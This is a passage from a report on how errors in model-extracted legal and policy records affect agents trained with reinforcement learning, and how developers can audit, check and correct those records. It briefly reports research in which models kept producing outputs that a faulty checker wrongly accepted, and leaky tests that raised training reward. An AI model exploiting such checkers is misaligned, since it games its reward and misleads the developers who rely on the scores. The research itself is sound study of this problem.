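However, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so an answer graded wrongly once was usually graded correctly the next time. They say their planted errors do not represent persistent blind spots, and a wrong label in a legal dataset stays wrong every time the agent sees it. Reversing individual answers also did more harm than reversing whole groups. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge left the model at 0.70, compared with 0.90 when training with real tests. Other models tolerate fewer errors. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, one Qwen model learned almost normally with 40% of its rewards reversed, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

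Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used wrong answers that a model had produced, which are closer to the errors an annotator model makes. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in mathematics fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a small loss despite the paper's title, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Some natural errors do even less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and that the model didn't exploit them more over 800 steps.

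A developer could therefore reasonably expect that scattered mistakes in a few percent of records won't ruin an agent. These results are much weaker evidence about mistakes that all fall on one exception, because failing on that exception would barely lower a general accuracy score.

Another argument is that large models have already learned the exceptions in pretraining, the earlier stage in which they are trained on huge amounts of text. This is plausible for well-known law. Pretraining can even matter more than the rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. The test problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data. A legal agent might likewise behave well because of its earlier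 training, and its developers would wrongly credit the extracted records.

But training can also undo what a model knows. The models in the "python" experiment could solve about a fifth of the problems at the start and almost none at the end. And a model that has read a rule doesn't necessarily apply it. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a test with rules from several fields, including tax and cybersecurity, models received the original documents and had to identify which rules applied. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62%. Even when the researchers supplied the correct rules, it scored only 60% on applying them. Those rules are probably more obscure than the exceptions in a famous statute, but the exceptions in most companies' policies are also more obscure than those.

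Developers also train agents on data other than extracted records, give them instructions and have people check their work. Egashira and colleagues tested a simple version of this by switching between the faulty checker and an accurate one. Using the accurate checker once every ten steps was enough for the stalled models to recover. The collapsed models needed it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the outputs that the faulty checker had wrongly accepted, but they also learned to solve the problem.

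This is encouraging for an agent whose other training covers the same rules. The accurate checker could correct any arithmetic answer, whereas other training data can restore a missing exception only if it contains that exception. That data may well include the rule that protects a nurse who reports unsafe staffing, but it is much less likely to include one company's rule that a manager can approve a $200 watch.

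## Finding and correcting extraction errors

An agent is unlikely to learn one company's gift rule from anything but this training data, so the extracted record has to be correct. Developers can improve the schema, check records automatically and have experts audit a sample, and each of these remedies finds errors that the others miss.

### Adding the missing fields

The M&T Bank record had no field for the stage of the case or for who was speaking. The table shows the record's third step, as printed in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, next to a version with more fields.

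| Field | Original record | Re-encoded record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | Order of 11 September 2018, No. 1:16-cv-00375, with the passage copied in |
| Procedural posture | Missing | Motion to dismiss |
| Speaker | Missing | The plaintiffs |
| Party | M&T Bank | The plan's committee and its members |
| Conduct | Left members in costlier funds that "provided identical investment management services" | Allegedly offered retail shares when cheaper institutional shares were available |
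| Exception or defence | Missing | The defendants say retail shares gave the plan more liquidity |
| Ruling | Missing | The claim can go ahead |
| Was it a breach? | Negative | Not decided |

The speaker field matters most here because the original record presents as fact that the plan "failed to use its bargaining power", while PLANSPONSOR attributes that accusation to the lawsuit. The party and the ruling match Castro-Pagan's report, which also gives the docket number.

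The original label "unsure" could mean that the court had left a question open or that the model couldn't interpret the passage. A better schema would have separate labels, "not decided" and "unclear", because only an unclear record needs a lawyer to look at it again. A "not decided" record gives an agent no verdict to learn from, so all five negative M&T labels would be removed from the training data. The developer would gain a record of what the judge decided, including the dismissal of the fiduciary claims against the companies. Mealey's (2018), a legal news service, reported that dismissal two days after the order.

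The exceptions field for rules should be compulsory, with "none in this passage" as a permitted answer. Otherwise a blank could mean either that the passage has no exception or that the model missed it. This option matters because, as *From Judgments to Issues* warns, requiring elements the text doesn't contain encourages the model to invent them.

The schema printed in the appendix of *Executable Governance for AI* has no field for conditions or exceptions, and it rejects records with extra fields. The paper reports scores for conditions and exceptions, so the experiments probably used a fuller schema. But anyone who copied the printed version would have to put every exception in the requirement field or lose it.

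That schema requires every rule to name its document, citation and passage. Including the passage's text as well lets a reviewer check the record without searching for the source. If the company later amends a paragraph, the developer can find every rule and scenario that came from it.

Software can easily check a record's format but not its accuracy. For example, an annotator model that mistakes the complaint for the court's findings may enter "the court" as the speaker. In the Italian tax-court study, fewer than 3% of outputs had broken syntax and fewer than 5% violated the schema. The researchers reran those judgments until the output passed, but a correctly formatted record that named the wrong winner would have passed without a rerun.

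### Checking citations against the judgment

The Italian study also checked one kind of content, the list of legal sources behind each decision. For each statute, court decision or administrative document that the model listed, a filter tried three comparisons in order and kept the citation as soon as one succeeded:

1. It converted the citation and the judgment to lower case, removed spaces and punctuation, and looked for the citation in the judgment.
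2. A parser called Linkoln converted the citation, and every citation in the judgment, to standard identifiers. Two different ways of writing the same law would then match.
3. The filter looked for the document's number in the judgment, then for its year within 100 characters on either side.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year, so the experts compiled a list of 182 recognized principles with their alternative names. The filter kept a principle only if it was on the list and its name appeared in the judgment.

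In 50 judgments, the model produced 264 citations, and the experts classed 31 of them as fabricated. The filter removed 29 of the fabricated citations and 7 (3%) of the valid ones, which reduced the share of fabricated citations from 11.7% to 0.9%.

Much of the filter's success came from removing fabricated principles. Only 29 of the 264 citations were principles, but they included 20 of the 31 fabrications. The filter removed all 20, including 12 whose words appeared in the judgment but named a legal concept that isn't a principle. It also caught 9 of the other 11 fabrications. The two it missed were court decisions for which the model named the wrong court but gave a number and year that matched figures in the judgment.

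The filter can also miss a fabrication when the model groups several citations in one entry, because the filter removes an entry only if every citation in it fails.

A larger limitation is that the filter checks whether the judgment mentions a source, not whether the judge relied on it. Italian judgments often summarize the parties' arguments, so a case that only the losing side cited can pass the filter. Searching only the judge's reasoning would help, but headings vary so much that the researchers' software could find that section in only some judgments.

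### Quotations, reconstructions and contradictions

Quotation matching extends the same idea to facts and verdicts. The annotator model must copy the words that support each entry, and a program checks that those words appear in the source. This would catch a confession that the model had invented, but not the M&T error, because the quoted words do appear in the judge's summary of the complaint, though only as an accusation. A reviewer needs the surrounding sentences to see who is speaking.

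Quotation matching also can't find omissions, since a missing exception has no quotation to check. To find them, a developer can have a second model reconstruct the clause from the record alone, then have a person or another model compare the result with the original. If the record of the privacy rule on deleting customers' files omits the part about under-18s, the reconstructed clause will lack it too, and the difference should be easy to see.

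This round-trip check can miss a dropped exception if the second model knows a famous statute well enough to restore the exception from memory. The check also compares the record with only one passage, so it can't reveal that another paragraph forbids deleting files subject to a court order.

A logical check can sometimes find that second kind of omission. Policy→Tests, the pipeline from *Executable Governance for AI*, has an optional check that translates rules into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for contradictions. If one extracted rule requires deleting a file on request and another requires keeping any file under a court order, the two conflict whenever a customer asks to delete such a file. The solver can flag the pair if the translation treats "delete" and "keep" as opposites. It would still miss the lost clause about under-18s. Some contradictions will also be in the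 original policy, and its authors have to resolve those.

Simple rules can do the same for court opinions once the schema includes the procedural posture. For example, a program could reject any record that combines a motion to dismiss with a finding of breach. That rule would have flagged all five negative M&T labels if the posture had been recorded correctly.

Policy→Tests can also make small changes to the source clause and extract the rule again. If "must" becomes "must not" and the extracted rule stays the same, the extraction is unreliable. The paper gives no separate results for this test or for the solver, so readers can't tell how many errors either one finds.

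### Asking another model, or the same one

Reviewers can use disagreement between models to find difficult passages. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is zero when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On their more reliable tasks, Gini impurity across 13 models averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three human coders agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. For comparison, a text on which two of the 13 models dissent would score 0.26.

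One recommendation is to have people review the texts on which models disagree and revise the instructions until clearer wording no longer helps. If some texts remain ambiguous, the share of records with a given label can be reported as a range. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are ambiguous and 270 of the other 900 are negative. The share of negative records is then between 27%, if none of the ambiguous ones are negative, and 37%, if they all are. The range is valid only if the labels on the unambiguous records are correct.

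Reviewing disagreements between models misses mistakes that all of them make. If every model treats the allegations in a complaint as findings, their agreement makes the record look reliable.

The problem is worse when a model checks its own output. Suppose it misreads 100 of 1,000 rulings. A checker with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would miss about 10 of those 100. The same model might repeat 90 of them, because it has the same training and responds to the same misleading wording. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave 70 wrong answers in a row when researchers reran the spacecraft cases it had missed. Asking a model to "reflect" on its records without rereading the source is even less effective, since nothing in the M&T record, for instance, shows how little the judge had decided.

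A different model from the one that extracted the record is a better checker, though models that learned from similar text may share some errors. A narrower question should also help. Asking "Who says that the two share classes were identical?" directs the model to the passage, whereas a model asked "Is this record accurate?" may approve a record because it sounds plausible. Someone still has to test the checker. Policy→Tests did not have people label its checking model's output, and judged the model's usefulness by whether the pipeline's scores improved.

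### Correcting an average with an audit

Experts can measure errors that models share if they audit records chosen at random. Suppose an annotator model labels 10,000 actions and marks 40% as wrong. A lawyer and the model then each label another 400 random actions from the same source. By the lawyer's labels, the model marked 44 acceptable actions as wrong and 4 wrong actions as acceptable.

Counting "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the average difference between the lawyer's label and the model's is (4 − 44) / 400, or −0.10. Adding this to the model's overall average gives the corrected share:

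0.40 + (−0.10) = 0.30

The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one random sample to another. The squared differences average 48/400, or 0.12, and subtracting the square of the average difference leaves a variance of 0.11. The model's own labels have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. The standard error is therefore:

√(0.11 / 400 + 0.24 / 10,000) ≈ 0.017

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 27% to 33%. With the lawyer's 400 labels alone, an estimate of 30% would have an interval of about 25.5% to 34.5%. Without the model, the lawyer would need to label about 700 actions to match the precision of the combined estimate.

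Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for many statistics, including medians and regression coefficients. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics. It requires no assumption about the model's accuracy, but an inaccurate model can make the interval wider than the one from human labels alone. If the model in the example got 30% of labels wrong, equally often in each direction, the interval would be about 5.5 points either side instead of 4.5. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically setting the weight given to the model's labels.

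The audited records must also be new to the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) requires the model to be independent of the audit data. Fang and colleagues advise keeping expert labels out of the prompt's examples and any further training. A developer who revises the prompt after seeing an audit therefore needs a new sample to evaluate the revised prompt.

A purely random audit may include few of the records that matter most. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method that lets researchers sample some records more often than others, as long as every record has a known chance of selection above zero. The method divides each difference found in the audit by that record's chance of selection. If the chance was 1 in 25, the difference counts 25 times, because the record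 represents 24 others that nobody checked.

An audit with enough records from each group can also correct comparisons between groups. For example, it can remove a false gap between companies and individuals that one average correction would leave in place. The correction can matter even when labels look accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

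#### Why the labels are still wrong

The audit shows that about 30% of the actions were wrong, not 40%. The corrected percentage is enough for a researcher who needs only that figure, but an agent learns from the individual labels. If the audit is typical, about 1,200 of the 10,000 labels are still incorrect, and the correction doesn't identify which ones.

Design-based supervised learning gives each record a corrected value, but that value is useful only when averaged with others. Suppose the model labels an action 1, the lawyer labels it 0, and the record had a 1 in 25 chance of being selected for the lawyer to label. In the simplest version of the method, its corrected value is 1 + 25 × (0 − 1), or −24, which would make no sense as a reward for one action.

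Some related methods correct the loss function, the measure of error that a statistical model minimizes as it learns. A developer could try something similar when training an agent. However, the main guarantees in *Prediction-Powered Inference* are for convex problems, where any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall, and training a large neural network is not convex. A correction based on a few hundred audited records might also be very noisy.

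An audit is more useful for training when it reveals a pattern in the errors. If 35 of the 44 false accusations came from rulings on motions to dismiss, the developer could rewrite the instructions, reprocess every ruling of that kind and audit a new sample.

All of this assumes the lawyer's labels are correct. Xu and colleagues suggest a small test of whether the task is the problem. Two people who know the subject but did not help create the reference labels do the task with the same instructions as the model and no time limit. If they make the same mistakes as the model, the instructions probably need more work than the model does.

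### How many records to audit

Even a random audit can easily miss a rare error. If an error affects a share p of records, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no affected records is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample needs about 3/p records.

*Executable Governance for AI* estimates that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes to write one rule. The last column is based on the assumption that carefully checking a rule takes as long as writing one.

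| Share of records with the error | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5–8 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25–40 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250–400 hours |

The lost exception for gifts that a manager had approved affected 50 of 1,000 scenarios, so an audit of 59 scenarios would probably find it. But suppose one rule in 200 has an exception to an exception, and the model drops it a fifth of the time. The error then affects 0.1% of rules. An audit of 56 rules, the number Rhodes and Singer's expert checked, would have about a 5% chance of including an affected rule.

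One example also can't show how often the model makes the mistake. To measure a 20% loss rate to within about eight points, the auditor needs 100 rules that contain such an exception. A random sample would need about 20,000 rules to include that many.

Auditing takes much less work if it starts with exceptions. A program can search for words such as "unless" and "except", and an expert can check 100 of the relevant passages in 8 to 13 hours. The program has to search the source passages, because a record that has lost its exception no longer contains the word. Some exceptions don't use such words, so the audit should also include a random sample of the other passages. An auditor who knows the sampling rate for each group can combine the results into one estimate.

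The auditor should write down the rule's conditions and exceptions before seeing the record, so that anything missing stands out.

### Alternatives to a single corrected label

Another option is to train on the full text, which avoids extraction errors. The agent then sees every exception, dissent and accusation, but has to work out the status of each. IBM's researchers concluded that raw policy text gives too little signal for a model to learn the policies. A compromise is to include the source passage with each record during training. This makes the examples longer but lets the agent see any qualifier missing from the record. It doesn't correct a wrong verdict, because the reward still comes from the label.

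When a passage is ambiguous, developers can keep several annotators' labels instead of choosing one. Suppose two of three lawyers think a clause permits an action (label 1) and the third thinks it forbids the action (label −1). A majority vote gives the action a reward of 1, while averaging the labels gives (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. If asking a manager first has a reward of 0.5, an agent trained on the majority label will act without asking, while one trained on the average will ask.

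That caution is right if the clause is ambiguous, but unnecessary if the third lawyer misread it. The labels alone don't show which happened, so the annotators should give reasons. A pipeline should also distinguish disagreement among annotators about what a court held from disagreement among the judges about what was right. Using three lawyers triples the cost of labelling. Three models are much cheaper, but if they all make the same mistake, the label will look certain even though it is wrong.

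Fine-tuning, or further training on expert labels, can teach an annotator model conventions that are hard to explain in a prompt. The *Lawma* results suggest that a few hundred examples may be enough for some labels. Labeling 300 examples at five to eight minutes each would take 25 to 40 hours, and complex opinions would take much longer. Fine-tuning also teaches the model the experts' consistent mistakes, and it can't recover information that the schema leaves out. The developer should check each field separately afterwards, since further training made one Brazilian model better overall but worse at verdicts.

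The simplest alternative is to pay for a stronger annotator model. Policy→Tests processed four documents for about $20, while its developers estimate that people would need 32 to 51 hours to write the same rules. Model costs are a small part of the budget at that price, but they matter more when a project needs hundreds of thousands of judgments. The Italian team spent about $1,150 and would have spent about $23,000 on a model twenty times as expensive.

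A cheaper plan would be to run the inexpensive model twice and use the stronger model only on judgments where the two runs differ. In the Italian test, the two runs found different sets of issues in 20 of 50 judgments. At that rate, processing the whole collection would cost about $11,500, half as much as using the stronger model throughout. But this plan would not catch judgments that the inexpensive model misread the same way both times.
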